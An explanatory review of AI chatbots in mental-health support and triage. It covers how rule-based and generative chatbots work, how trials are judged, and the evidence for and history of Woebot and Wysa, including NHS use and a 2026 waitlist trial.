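# AI chatbots in patient support and mental-health triage: what has been deployed and what remains in clinical trials

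## What health chatbots do and how "deployed" differs from "in trials"

A health chatbot is a computer program that converses in text or speech with patients, or with members of the public who have a health question. Researchers also call it a "conversational agent". Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist. Interest rose sharply after Apple released the voice assistant Siri, and again in 2016, when Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots, according to *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues, 2020).

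In *Assistive Chatbots for healthcare*, Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar (2023) reviewed the decade from 2013 and concluded that a handful of commercial chatbots were supporting patients, while non-commercial ones had reached clinical trials. This division is useful, but a chatbot can be both deployed and in trials, or neither. It is deployed when patients or the public can use it outside a research study, and in trials when researchers are measuring its effects on the people who use it.

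### The jobs chatbots do

*Roles, Users, Benefits, and Limitations of Chatbots in Health Care* (Laymouna, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sorted 161 studies from 2017 to 2023 by the chatbot's job, counting a study more than once if its chatbot had several. Mental-health support was the most common, with 46 studies. Healthy habits such as diet and exercise accounted for 30, counselling and treatment advice for 26, general health knowledge for 23, and monitoring or self-managing chronic illness for 22. Triage, screening, risk assessment and referral together accounted for only 14.

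An information chatbot answers questions or points people to services. A self-help chatbot leads the user through exercises, most often from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on thoughts and habits. For example, the user might write down a gloomy thought, look for exaggeration in it and try a fairer version. A monitoring chatbot asks a patient the same few questions every day or week and alerts a nurse if the answers cross a set limit. Intake means collecting a new patient's history, symptoms and questionnaire scores before the first appointment. Triage uses those answers to decide how urgently the person needs care and which service should give it.

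Mistakes are more serious in triage than in the other jobs, because a wrong decision can leave someone in danger on an ordinary waiting list. Researchers therefore judge screening and triage tools by their sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the tool correctly flags, and their specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool correctly does not flag. The October 2026 review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.93 and specificities of 0.80 to 0.96 for generative chatbots that screen for depression and anxiety. At the lower end of both ranges, the tool would miss 16 of every 100 people who have the condition and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 who do not.

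### From a message to a reply

Suppose a user types that she has felt alone since she moved to a new city. A rule-based chatbot follows a written decision tree and can only send prewritten replies, so it first has to place her message in a category, a step called intent recognition. The simplest programs search for keywords such as "alone" or "lonely". Others use a small statistical classifier, trained on example sentences, to assign the message to one of a fixed set of intents, such as lonely, anxious, wants to stop, or in crisis.

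The software also tracks the user's position in the tree. Each point in the tree has a stored message and several exits, and the intent "lonely" selects the exit that leads to the next point. A writer, often a psychologist, wrote the message stored there in advance. The program sends it, perhaps with the user's name filled in, offers buttons or a text box, and repeats the process with the user's reply.

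Woebot, a CBT chatbot from Woebot Labs, was rule-based in its first trial. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) describe its decision tree in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. The tree suggested answers but also accepted typed ones, and it used language processing at particular points to choose the next branch. Its structure was the same for every participant. A user who reported loneliness received a stored reply that began "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely". A message on the first day compared the program to a "choose your own adventure self-help book", which is a fair description of rule-based chatbots in general.

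This design is attractive in medicine because a clinician can read every sentence the program could send. It works less well when a user types something its designers did not foresee. Tudor Car and colleagues note that a keyword program then falls back on a default such as "Sorry, I did not understand". Misclassifying a message can do more harm than failing to recognise it, because the program then sends a fluent, sympathetic reply to something the user never said.

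Generative chatbots use a large language model to compose each reply instead of retrieving a stored one. The model takes the conversation so far and the developer's instructions, computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. The chatbot can therefore respond to messages nobody anticipated, but nobody can read all its replies before release. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists invented content and opaque decision-making among the drawbacks. Developers can reduce these risks with extra training, filters or human reviewers, and some combine generative and rule-based designs. Wysa, a self-help app that started out rule-based, now uses generative technology within a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for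 Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026).

An embodied agent is a chatbot in the form of an animated character that speaks, gestures and changes expression. The term describes what the user sees, not how the program composes its replies, which may come from a decision tree. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar cite an earlier review of 49 embodied agents for mental health, of which only seven had moved beyond the pilot phase and one had reached routine use.

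The best source on which health chatbots the public could download is a review in npj Digital Medicine, *Health-focused conversational agents in person-centered care* (Parmar, Ryu and colleagues, 2022). The team searched the Apple and Google stores in mid-2020, found 2,293 candidates, and narrowed them to 78 free English-language apps with a working or at least visible chatbot. They then talked to the chatbots and classified the dialogue. In 69 apps, the program led the user through a predetermined flowchart. One app filled in a form from the user's answers, which could come in any order, and two used statistical methods that allowed freer conversation. The team could not classify the remaining six. In 65 apps, the user mostly pressed buttons. Only four apps appeared to generate their replies, although many developers advertised artificial intelligence.

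Quality was poor. Twenty apps gave irrelevant replies, froze or produced unintelligible English, and only six drew on a named therapy or theory of behaviour. Sixty-two had no login or other security feature. Parmar and colleagues judged the designs from the outside and may have misread some. They also excluded 103 apps that required payment, an institutional login or a medical record number, or that they could not download in full, so they would have missed many of the chatbots that hospitals and employers buy. Chatbots used in research at the time were often just as rigid. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Milne-Ives, de Cock and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of chatbots that understand free text, and excluded 81 of the 293 papers selected for full reading because their chatbots could not understand it.

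*Cloze* (2026), a paper on research software, summarises a review of 160 studies of mental-health chatbots. In that review, systems built on large language models went from almost none of the new studies before 2023 to 45% in 2024. Only 16% of the studies of these systems had tested whether patients got better.

### How a trial decides whether a chatbot works

Most trials of mental-health chatbots rely on two short questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, including poor sleep, loss of interest and thoughts of suicide. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5 to 9 suggest mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate depression, and 15 or more a more severe depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.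 Moderate anxiety starts at about 10 and severe anxiety at about 15. Both questionnaires are self-reports, and neither amounts to a diagnosis.

Researchers validated these questionnaires with fixed wording in a fixed order. A generative chatbot may paraphrase the questions or scatter them through a conversation. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that the resulting scores should be considered provisional until someone has compared them with scores from the standard form.

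People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many improve over the following weeks with or without treatment. If everyone in a study gets the chatbot, that improvement will look like an effect of the chatbot. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison group. The groups are then similar on average at the start, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

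What a trial can show depends largely on what the comparison group gets. A waitlist group gets nothing from the study until the end. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* describes a pilot in which half the adolescents used a version of Woebot for 12 weeks while the other half waited and could have the app afterwards. Both halves kept their usual care from a primary-care doctor. This design can show whether the chatbot works better than waiting, but not whether the content of the therapy caused any improvement, because the chatbot group also received attention and had reason to expect to get better. An active control is a harder test because the comparison group also does something, such as reading a self-help book. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 randomised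 trials, of which 18 used a waitlist, 15 an active control and 8 ordinary care.

To compare trials, researchers convert the result into an effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. Take an invented trial with 40 people in each group. Both groups start with an average PHQ-9 of 14. After four weeks the chatbot group averages 10.5 and the waitlist group 12.5, with standard deviations of 5 and 6 (the first Woebot trial had similar ones at the start). The pooled standard deviation is the square root of (5² + 6²)/2, or about 5.5. The effect size is then:

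d = (12.5 − 10.5) / 5.5 ≈ 0.36

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, so this result is between small and moderate. Many papers report Hedges' g, which corrects slightly downward for small samples and here also rounds to 0.36. The chatbot's benefit was two points on a 27-point scale, and the average participant in either group still had moderate depression.

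Without a control group, the same numbers would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. The chatbot group's score fell by 3.5 points, and dividing 3.5 by 5.5 gives an effect size of 0.64. This is nearly double the true difference because it includes the 1.5 points by which people on the waitlist also improved. Single-group studies can produce very large effect sizes this way. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, includes a single-group study of a mindfulness chatbot with an effect size of 1.53 on depression.

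Some trials test whether a chatbot is about as good as an existing treatment. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the chatbot's results can be and still be acceptable, say two PHQ-9 points. If the plausible range for the difference runs from one point better than the therapist to 1.5 points worse, the chatbot counts as non-inferior. If it runs from one point better to three points worse, the result is inconclusive, even though a conventional test would find "no significant difference". Small trials are prone to having "no significant difference" mistaken for non-inferiority. The same scoping review lists a four-week comparison in which Woebot was reportedly non-inferior to a CBT group with a clinician, and adds that the trial reported neither an effect size nor a significance test.

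Attrition is the share of participants who stop using the chatbot or leave the study. If the people who leave are the ones who feel no better, the average among those who stay will look too good. Careful analysts therefore keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and estimate the missing scores, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Jabir and colleagues counted only people who did not complete the end-of-treatment assessment, and put attrition from the chatbot groups at about 22% overall, with 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Outside a trial, where no researcher sends reminders or payments, there is little reason to expect people to stay longer.

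### The road to deployment, and ways around it

Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar divide a chatbot's development and use into research and design, software development, pilot testing, deployment, and testing after deployment. They put randomised trials under pilot testing, but pilots and full trials have different purposes. A pilot enrols perhaps a few dozen people, mainly to find out whether they will use the program and fill in the questionnaires. A full trial sets its main outcome beforehand and enrols enough people to measure it. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.4 from final scores alone, researchers need roughly 100 people in each group. Many chatbot studies have been far smaller, including some randomised ones, so randomisation is weak evidence that a product has got past the pilot stage.

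Chatbots should be monitored after deployment. A rare failure, such as a mishandled suicidal message, may never occur among 100 volunteers but occur every week among 100,000 users. Developers also change their products, so the version in the app store may differ from the one in the published trial. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven schemes for evaluating generative mental-health tools and found that two called for some evaluation after launch. None set out a systematic way to record harmful events.

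The technology does not force developers to take these steps in order. App stores do not require a randomised trial, and a general-purpose language model can act as a therapist as soon as a user asks it to. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) notes that millions of people already use public platforms offering chatbots marketed for therapy or wellness, despite calls for clear guidelines. On the companion service Character.ai, one persona titled "Licensed CBT Therapist" had reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats. Golden and Aboujaoude repeat this figure in a paper that calls such products largely unstudied or understudied.

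It is also common for a tool to have trial evidence but not be available to the public. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a systematic review that screened 5,464 abstracts and found five mental-health apps supported by randomised trials, none of which could be bought in January 2014. These were apps in general rather than chatbots, but chatbots face the same problem. Academic teams build a program on a research grant and rarely have the staff or servers to keep it running. Tr'al results can also be published after a product has been withdrawn. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a randomised trial of Woebot in people with ringing in the ears, was published in April 2026, after the company had withdrawn the app.

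### Testing the 2023 survey's classification

Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar found their chatbots by checking the reference lists of earlier reviews (backward snowballing), then searching Google with keywords from those references. They kept only two phone apps, chosen for high user ratings and a mention of AI in the store description. They acknowledge that the result is a selection. They applied the ratings rule loosely. Among the apps they discuss, Wysa had 4.7 stars on Google Play, while Wisdo, a support community for lonely people, had 3.5.

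They then sorted the mental-health programs by ownership. They classed Woebot, the Canadian information chatbot MIRA, the European well-being app ChatPal, the workplace tool iHelpr, the writing coach SISU and an experimental program for stress as non-commercial. They classed Tess, Wysa and Wisdo as commercial, and described them as available at a cost to individuals or organisations. They put all the physical-health programs in a separate group still in research and development. They thought MIRA and ChatPal were the most likely to reach public services next, and saw lack of trust among both patients and professionals as the main obstacle. They cite a survey of 100 mental-health experts in which 23% considered chatbots unimportant and 11% very important. In their view, ChatGPT, then a few months old, had raised the standard of conversation but had not earned trust on patient safety.

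The survey wrongly lists Woebot as non-commercial. Fitzpatrick and colleagues call the program "commercially developed" and give Woebot Labs as an author affiliation. Participants reached it through a messaging app on a phone or desktop, whereas the survey says it had to be installed on a stand-alone computer. By 2023 it had long been in public use. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* draws on data from 100,009 people who registered between November 2019 and April 2020, and another 77,203 who registered in six weeks that summer. The error weakens the survey's contrast between commercial products in use and non-commercial ones in trials, because Woebot, which it names as the most trialled of its non-commercial chatbots, was the best example. Woebot was a commercial product that had several trials and was in public use throughout.

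Wisdo's problem, by contrast, is that it is hardly a chatbot. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar tried the app, found that people gave the support, and wrote that they could not tell where AI was involved. The AI is used for matching. Talkspace, an online therapy company, announced in October 2025 that it was buying Wisdo (Talkspace, 2025). A Talkspace executive told MedCity News (2025) that the software connects members with peers who have lived through something similar, while certified coaches run the groups. Wisdo advertises "no bots, just genuine people" in its App Store listing. The survey's figures for Wisdo's benefits, including up to 60% less loneliness, come from the company's website. Removing Wisdo reduces the survey's count of commercial chatbots in use from three to two, and adding Woebot brings it back to three.

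Surprisingly, the search found no commercial chatbot for physical health. Parmar and colleagues had published a review of 78 apps more than a year earlier, and 47 of those dealt with primary care. Twenty-two assessed symptoms, and 16 went on to list possible diagnoses, as commercial symptom checkers do. Some of the apps barely worked, and a download doesn't prove that a clinic used one, but they count as "deployed" because the public could get them. The search method probably explains why it missed such apps. Reference lists lead to programs that academics have written about, and the earlier reviews had mostly covered peer-reviewed studies, so the search would not have found a symptom checker whose maker published nothing. An app-store search, in turn, misses a hospital's trial program that was never publicly listed.

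## Woebot: a decade of trials and its withdrawal

Woebot opened to the public on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and later became a phone app. Its maker, Woebot Labs of San Francisco, raised $8 million in 2018, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company built versions for adults, adolescents, new mothers and people with drug or alcohol problems. Some of these existed only for research, so good trial results did not always come from the app the public could download. The company, by then called Woebot Health, retired the app on 30 June 2025.

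### One session

The 2017 version of Woebot, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe, began by asking about the user's situation, with a question such as "What's going on in your world right now?" It then asked how the user was feeling, and the user answered with a word or an emoji. If the answer was "anxious", the program sent a sympathetic reply written for that mood and offered to help with whatever was worrying the user. If the user was calmer, it went on to a lesson, either a short video or a word game about cognitive distortions, the habits of thought that CBT tries to correct. An example is a student treating one bad mark as proof that she will fail her degree.

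A conversation took between 90 seconds and ten minutes. The program asked whether she had a goal for the next two weeks, and in later sessions it checked her progress. Every day or two it sent a message to start the next conversation, and once a week it sent a chart of her moods with a short description. The program could do most of this with only her mood, her goal and a calendar, without understanding anything about the exam.

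Later versions kept the same sequence. The adolescent app had a menu of 19 moods, and after an exercise it asked whether the user felt better, worse or the same. The software also searched typed messages for words that might indicate a crisis. If it found any, it asked the user to confirm and then listed helplines.

### The 2017 trial

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited through social media pages aimed at students of one US university. They asked all 204 registrants to confirm by email. Of the 115 replies, 45 appeared to come from automated accounts, which left 70 people aged 18 to 28. A computer assigned 34 of them to two weeks of Woebot and 36 to an e-book on student depression from the National Institute of Mental Health, and everyone knew which they had. The students had reported symptoms but did not need a diagnosis to take part. The researchers called them a nonclinical group, although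 three-quarters had GAD-7 scores in the severe range.

At the end of the trial, the average PHQ-9 score, adjusted for starting scores, was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group. The effect size was 0.44, close to moderate. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, with average GAD-7 scores of 17.4 for Woebot and 16.8 for the e-book. Among students who completed the second questionnaire, anxiety fell somewhat in both groups.

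The depression result is weaker than the effect size suggests. Only 9% of the Woebot group dropped out, against 31% of the e-book group, so the analysts had to estimate nearly a third of that group's scores. The e-book contained no CBT, and nothing prompted the students to return to it. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of a friendly message every day or two. The pattern within the PHQ-9 is also odd for a treatment aimed at mood. In the Woebot group, the largest change by far was on the question about slowed or restless movement (an effect size of 2.09), while "feeling down" barely changed (0.14). Nobody checked whether the improvement lasted beyond about two weeks.

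The students checked in with Woebot 12 times on average over the two weeks and rated their satisfaction at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the e-book. The most common complaint, from ten people, was that Woebot misinterpreted them or couldn't handle an unexpected answer. Four reported that the conversation repeated in a loop.

The trial was also small. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had calculated that 70 people were enough to detect an effect size of 0.4, but this is true only if starting scores predict final scores very closely. For a later trial, they recommended more participants, a longer course and a follow-up, with an interactive online CBT program as the comparison. Such a program would provide the same kind of therapy without Woebot's conversation, making it easier to attribute any difference between the groups to the chatbot.

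### Adolescents

A team at Washington University in St Louis ran the pilot reported in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*. They randomised 18 patients aged 13 to 17 and analysed data from 17 of them. After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 3.3 points in the group given the app and by 2 points in the waitlist group.

The app group improved by only 1.3 points more than the other group, an effect size of about 0.2, which could easily be chance in a sample of 17. The paper gives a large effect size, 0.98, because the team calculated it from the final scores (6.8 and 12.9), even though the app group had started almost five points lower (10.1 against 14.9). *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* nevertheless cites the 0.98 as evidence of greater improvement. The adolescents used the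 app less than the students had in 2017, opening it on an average of six days in four weeks.

Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, compared the app with clinician-led group therapy. The patients had come to a children's hospital in Virginia with depression or anxiety, and staff had judged their needs to be routine. Seventy-one used the app for four weeks, and the other 70 joined four weekly one-hour CBT sessions by video. According to the trial's protocol (Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), a licensed clinician led each session for up to ten adolescents.

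This non-inferiority trial measured depression with the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24. The team decided in advance that the app would count as non-inferior if it was no more than two points worse than group CBT. The average score fell from 10.7 to 8.8 with the app and from 11.2 to 9.4 with group CBT. At four weeks the app group was 0.67 points better off, with a plausible range from 2.30 points better to 0.96 points worse (0.82 in the abstract). Both versions of the lower limit are within the two-point margin, so the app was non-inferior.

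The trial allowed the app to fall short of CBT by two points, but the CBT group itself improved by only 1.7, so a treatment with no effect could have fallen within the margin. There was no untreated group, and the waitlisted adolescents in St Louis had improved by two points over the same period. Gleason and colleagues showed that Woebot did about as well as a short course of group therapy, but could not show that either did better than waiting.

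The team also enrolled only 141 adolescents, having planned to enrol 260 and expected about 172 to finish. Of these 141, 28% lacked a complete final PHQ-8 score, partly because an automatic reminder failed. The analysts estimated each missing score five times and used the average, which makes the result look more precise than it is. The conclusion was the same when they counted only the adolescents with real final scores. Woebot Health funded the trial, including the on-site staff and the payments to participants, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

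This trial had the most careful safety arrangements of any Woebot study. If the software detected worrying language and the adolescent confirmed being in crisis, it would alert an on-call clinician, who would phone the parent or guardian. The software flagged messages three times, none of them an emergency. One adolescent wanted help for a friend, another was asking about a gift card, and the third had written about "dyed" hair.

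False alarms like these do little harm, but they don't show how many real crises the software would miss. The hospital had already excluded anyone with recent suicidal plans, so there were few crises to detect. In St Louis, by contrast, 10 of the 17 adolescents gave at least one PHQ-9 answer that called for a check on suicide risk. The researchers found these answers through the questionnaire, outside the app, and a child psychiatrist was available to follow up.

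A larger trial would address part of the comparison problem. Veeva's copy of a registry entry, *digital therapeutic vs psychoeducation for management of mild to moderate depression*, describes a blinded trial comparing the adolescent app with educational material in 246 participants.

### New mothers, substance use and tinnitus

Woebot Health's most ambitious clinical goal was to treat depression after childbirth. Suharwardy and colleagues (2023) tested Woebot for six weeks in a randomised trial of women who had recently given birth. Depression scores in the Woebot group fell significantly from baseline on one questionnaire, but this comparison within a single group provides little evidence that the chatbot caused the improvement.

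Prochaska and colleagues (2021) developed a version of Woebot for problematic drinking and drug use and studied its usability. They then compared it with a waitlist in a randomised trial and reported that its users had a larger drop in the number of occasions on which they drank or used drugs. People on the waitlist received neither CBT nor regular messages, so the question from the 2017 trial remains open.

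The most impressive figures come from a study with no control group. Chiauzzi, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave an adult version of Woebot to 256 people for eight weeks and reported the results in *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*. Among the 111 who began with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, the average score fell by 7.3 points, an effect size of 1.23. Anxiety fell by a similar amount among those who began with a high GAD-7 score.

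Some of these people would have improved anyway, and some were also seeing a therapist or taking medication, so the seven-point fall is not a safe estimate of the chatbot's own effect. In the Virginia trial, adolescents who started with a score above 9 improved by 3.8 points with Woebot and by 2.9 points with group CBT. They were younger and had only four weeks, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. Staff did not monitor the crisis alerts in the adult study. Users who confirmed a crisis received a list of helplines and some exercises.

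*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a trial published in 2026, is useful because its authors worked at Leeds Trinity University and declared no conflicts of interest. It covers 105 adults whose average age was 54 and who had had ringing in the ears for an average of more than ten years. For eight weeks, they either used Woebot or a tinnitus chatbot called Tinnibot, or were on a waiting list.

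| Average score, before → after | Waitlist | Woebot | Tinnibot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 9.3 → 9.6 | 10.0 → 8.1 | 12.0 → 8.9 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 8.5 → 9.2 | 8.8 → 7.4 | 10.9 → 8.4 |
| Tinnitus distress (0 to 100) | 49.3 → 49.2 | 50.1 → 42.7 | 52.7 → 39.4 |

Woebot users' depression scores improved by about two points, while the waitlist group's scores changed little. This is the best independent evidence that Woebot improved mood, and it suggests the benefit was small. Only Tinnibot reduced tinnitus distress by an amount the researchers considered clinically meaningful. Its users also started with the worst scores on all three measures, so they had the most room to improve.

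The trial had several weaknesses. The researchers did not register it in advance or record how much participants used the apps. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. An overall test found that change over time differed significantly among the three groups, but the follow-up tests compared each group with its own starting point rather than comparing Woebot directly with the waitlist.

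### The "human-level bond"

Therapists have long held that treatment works better when patient and therapist get along and agree on what they are doing. Researchers call this the working alliance and measure it with a short questionnaire. Five Woebot Health employees gave the questionnaire to the app's users, replacing the word "therapist" with "Woebot", and published the results in 2021 as *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*.

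The questionnaire has 12 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Four of them measure the bond, including "I believe Woebot likes me" and "Woebot and I respect each other". The average bond score was 3.8, compared with 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT in earlier studies. The company's researchers concluded that the bond with Woebot was comparable.

The analysis includes 36,070 of the 177,212 people eligible during the two recruitment periods, about one in five. It covers only users who completed both the alliance questionnaire and a two-question depression screen within five days of first using the app. The researchers left out people who declined, and those who had already lost interest would not have got that far. Users who disliked Woebot from the start are therefore unlikely to have lowered the score.

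Patients in the comparison studies also answered later, after two to eight weeks of therapy, by which time they could have become disappointed. Woebot's users answered in their first week, and the chatbot itself asked the questions. The company did not share the data, so outsiders cannot test how much these differences matter.

Scores were lower on the statements about getting something done. Users gave 2.5 to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change. After five days, they seem to have found Woebot more likeable than useful, though that may be too soon to expect more. The study did not follow them to see whether those who felt a stronger bond recovered better.

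Gleason and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning adolescents to Woebot or a clinician-led CBT group and measuring the bond in both groups after four weeks. The typical bond score was 4.30 for Woebot and 4.25 for the clinician. But the adolescents in the CBT group had met the clinician only in group video sessions, for four hours at most, so the result supports a claim about brief group therapy, not individual therapy. The company's promotional claim was broader. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* describes Woebot's bond with patients as comparable to the one between patients and human therapists "in more traditional settings".

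### WB001 and the end of the app

The public app was a nonprescription self-help product. Woebot Health needed authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a version as a treatment for a particular illness. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's candidate, WB001 for postpartum depression, a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. WB001 never received marketing authorisation, and no results from a WB001 trial appear to have been published. According to the DiMe case study, the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's adult, adolescent or maternal-health products either.

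In April 2025 the company emailed its users that the app would close. They could download their conversations until 30 June, HLTH reported, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July. A company that anonymises data by removing names and email addresses can still keep the rest, and what people tell a therapy chatbot may identify them even without a name. Users had already agreed at registration that Woebot Health could use their de-identified data for research, which made the bond study possible.

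Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that she blamed the withdrawal on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). This had been a problem even before the company considered adding generative AI. Language models made it worse because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on them. Darcy also thought AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it, according to the summary of STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

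Her account explains why WB001 stalled better than it explains why the app closed. The public version had run for eight years without FDA authorisation, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the agency ordered its removal. But the app still cost money to run, and if the company was counting on an authorised product to pay for it, losing that prospect could have been enough reason to close it. By 2025 Woebot, which used prewritten replies, also had to compete with general-purpose chatbots that could answer almost anything.

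Woebot Health had been working on a generative successor. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, describes an exploratory randomised trial of it, run by the company's own staff. After the closure, the FDA asked an advisory committee to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy device built on a large language model.

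That came too late for the app. According to Aguilar, when it closed, Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would fall outside the FDA's authority. As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced what it is.

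## Wysa: a commercial self-help app used by employers and the NHS

Wysa launched publicly in 2017, the same year as Woebot, and is still running. Its maker, originally called Touchkin and now Wysa, operates in India, North America and the UK. The basic chatbot is free. The company charges for extra content and human coaching, and sells access to employers, insurers and health services.

### What the user gets

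A new user chooses a nickname and does not have to give an email address or phone number. The instructions for use (Wysa, 2025) divide the app into a space for conversation and a library of short exercises, grouped by topics such as low mood, worry and sleep. In the original design, the conversation mainly leads the user to the exercises. Like other rule-based chatbots, the program matches what the user types to prewritten text and then suggests a suitable exercise. If a user writes that she has no energy, for instance, the program might ask which activities usually give her some and help her schedule one. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* lists scheduling such activities among the app's techniques, along with gratitude exercises and reframing gloomy thoughts.

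Users can pay to exchange text messages with a human coach. The coach can read a user's conversations with the chatbot unless the user turns this off, according to Wysa's *Privacy & Terms (child-friendly version)*.

The company has since added generative features. Its log of changes to its terms and privacy policy first lists a section on generative AI in July 2023 (Wysa, 2026). A separate service called Wysa+ Generative AI followed in July 2024. By December 2025 the company was also using a large language model to classify conversations by risk. Wysa names OpenAI as a supplier for its apps that include generative AI, which implies that some versions still don't include it.

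In Gupta's *Architecting zero downtime for mental wellbeing AI at 1.5M requests a quarter*, Wysa's head of AI describes a system that handled more than 1.5 million language-model requests in the first three months of 2026. Wysa probably generated far fewer replies, because a single reply can take separate requests to classify the message, write the answer and check it. The models belong to several outside companies, whose content filters at first rejected legitimate messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Wysa had to negotiate different settings with each supplier and must recheck them whenever a supplier updates its models.

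### Employers and the NHS

Employers usually give their staff a code that unlocks the paid content for 12 months. OneDigital Resourcing Edge, a Texas company that manages other businesses' human resources, announced through Business Wire that it would offer Wysa to the employees of all its clients. Wysa also runs the chatbot on mindline.sg, a mental-health site in Singapore. On its home page, Wysa says it has helped 6 million people and lists 11 million "lives covered", an insurance term for people entitled to a service whether or not they use it. Imperial College London's *Wysa and Imperial to test AI mental health tool for girls* reports more than seven million users. None of these numbers shows how many people use the app now.

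In England, Wysa's main customer is NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, which people can join without seeing a doctor first. Wysa's *AI and IAPT the pathway forward* (2022), a slide deck for the programme, then called IAPT, proposes uses for the app from prevention to aftercare. Anyone in the area could use it for self-help, and patients could use it while waiting for treatment. Therapists could prescribe one of 11 structured CBT programmes, and patients could keep the app after discharge to help prevent relapse.

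A second product, the Digital Referral Assistant, is a chatbot that collects a patient's details and questionnaire scores and passes them to the service's record system. According to Wysa's *FAQs*, it follows written rules to choose the next question and flag answers that need a clinician's attention, and it does not suggest diagnoses. A clinician still does the triage. Wysa used the term "e-triage" in its policies until April 2025, when it switched to the more accurate "digital front door".

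The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended the assistant and a competitor, Limbic Access, in July 2025. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use the assistant for three years while the company collects better evidence. Setup costs a service £10,180, and each referral costs between £1.39 and £3.90. NICE did not assess the self-help app, so the recommendation does not cover it.

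The number of NHS services that use Wysa today is uncertain. NICE wrote only that the assistant was live in "several". The most specific count available is from the trade publication Health Tech Digital, which reported 31 services and more than 178,000 patients since 2022. Wysa's 2026 web page *Digital support across the whole NHS TT pathway* gives a higher total of over 185,000 people and quotes managers in Dorset and in Coventry and Warwickshire, but it does not give the number of services. These totals are cumulative, so they would not fall if a service stopped using Wysa. The 178,000 patients used the referral assistant, and many of them may never have tried an exercise.

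### Two randomised trials

The trial that most closely matched how the NHS uses the app had a disappointing result. For *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) recruited adults with mild to moderate symptoms from the waiting lists of three Talking Therapies services in London. They randomly assigned two-thirds of the participants to 12 weeks of Wysa plus usual care, and the rest to usual care alone.

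The team planned to enrol 480 people but enrolled only 76. Approvals took longer than expected, the funding had a fixed end date, and many patients started treatment too quickly to qualify. Thirty of the 76 dropped out, leaving 46 for the analysis.

Average depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.6 points in both groups, from 11.9 to 9.3 with Wysa and from 11.0 to 8.4 without it. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points with Wysa and 3.7 without. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group ended 0.3 points worse on depression than the other group, with a plausible range from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. The researchers had set two points as a meaningful difference beforehand. Because the range includes both a benefit and a harm of that size, the trial does not establish whether Wysa works.

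Patients in both the Wysa group and the comparison group had an average of nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the trial, so it mostly tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy. It could not have found a benefit for people who are getting no other help, though such a benefit would be easier to detect.

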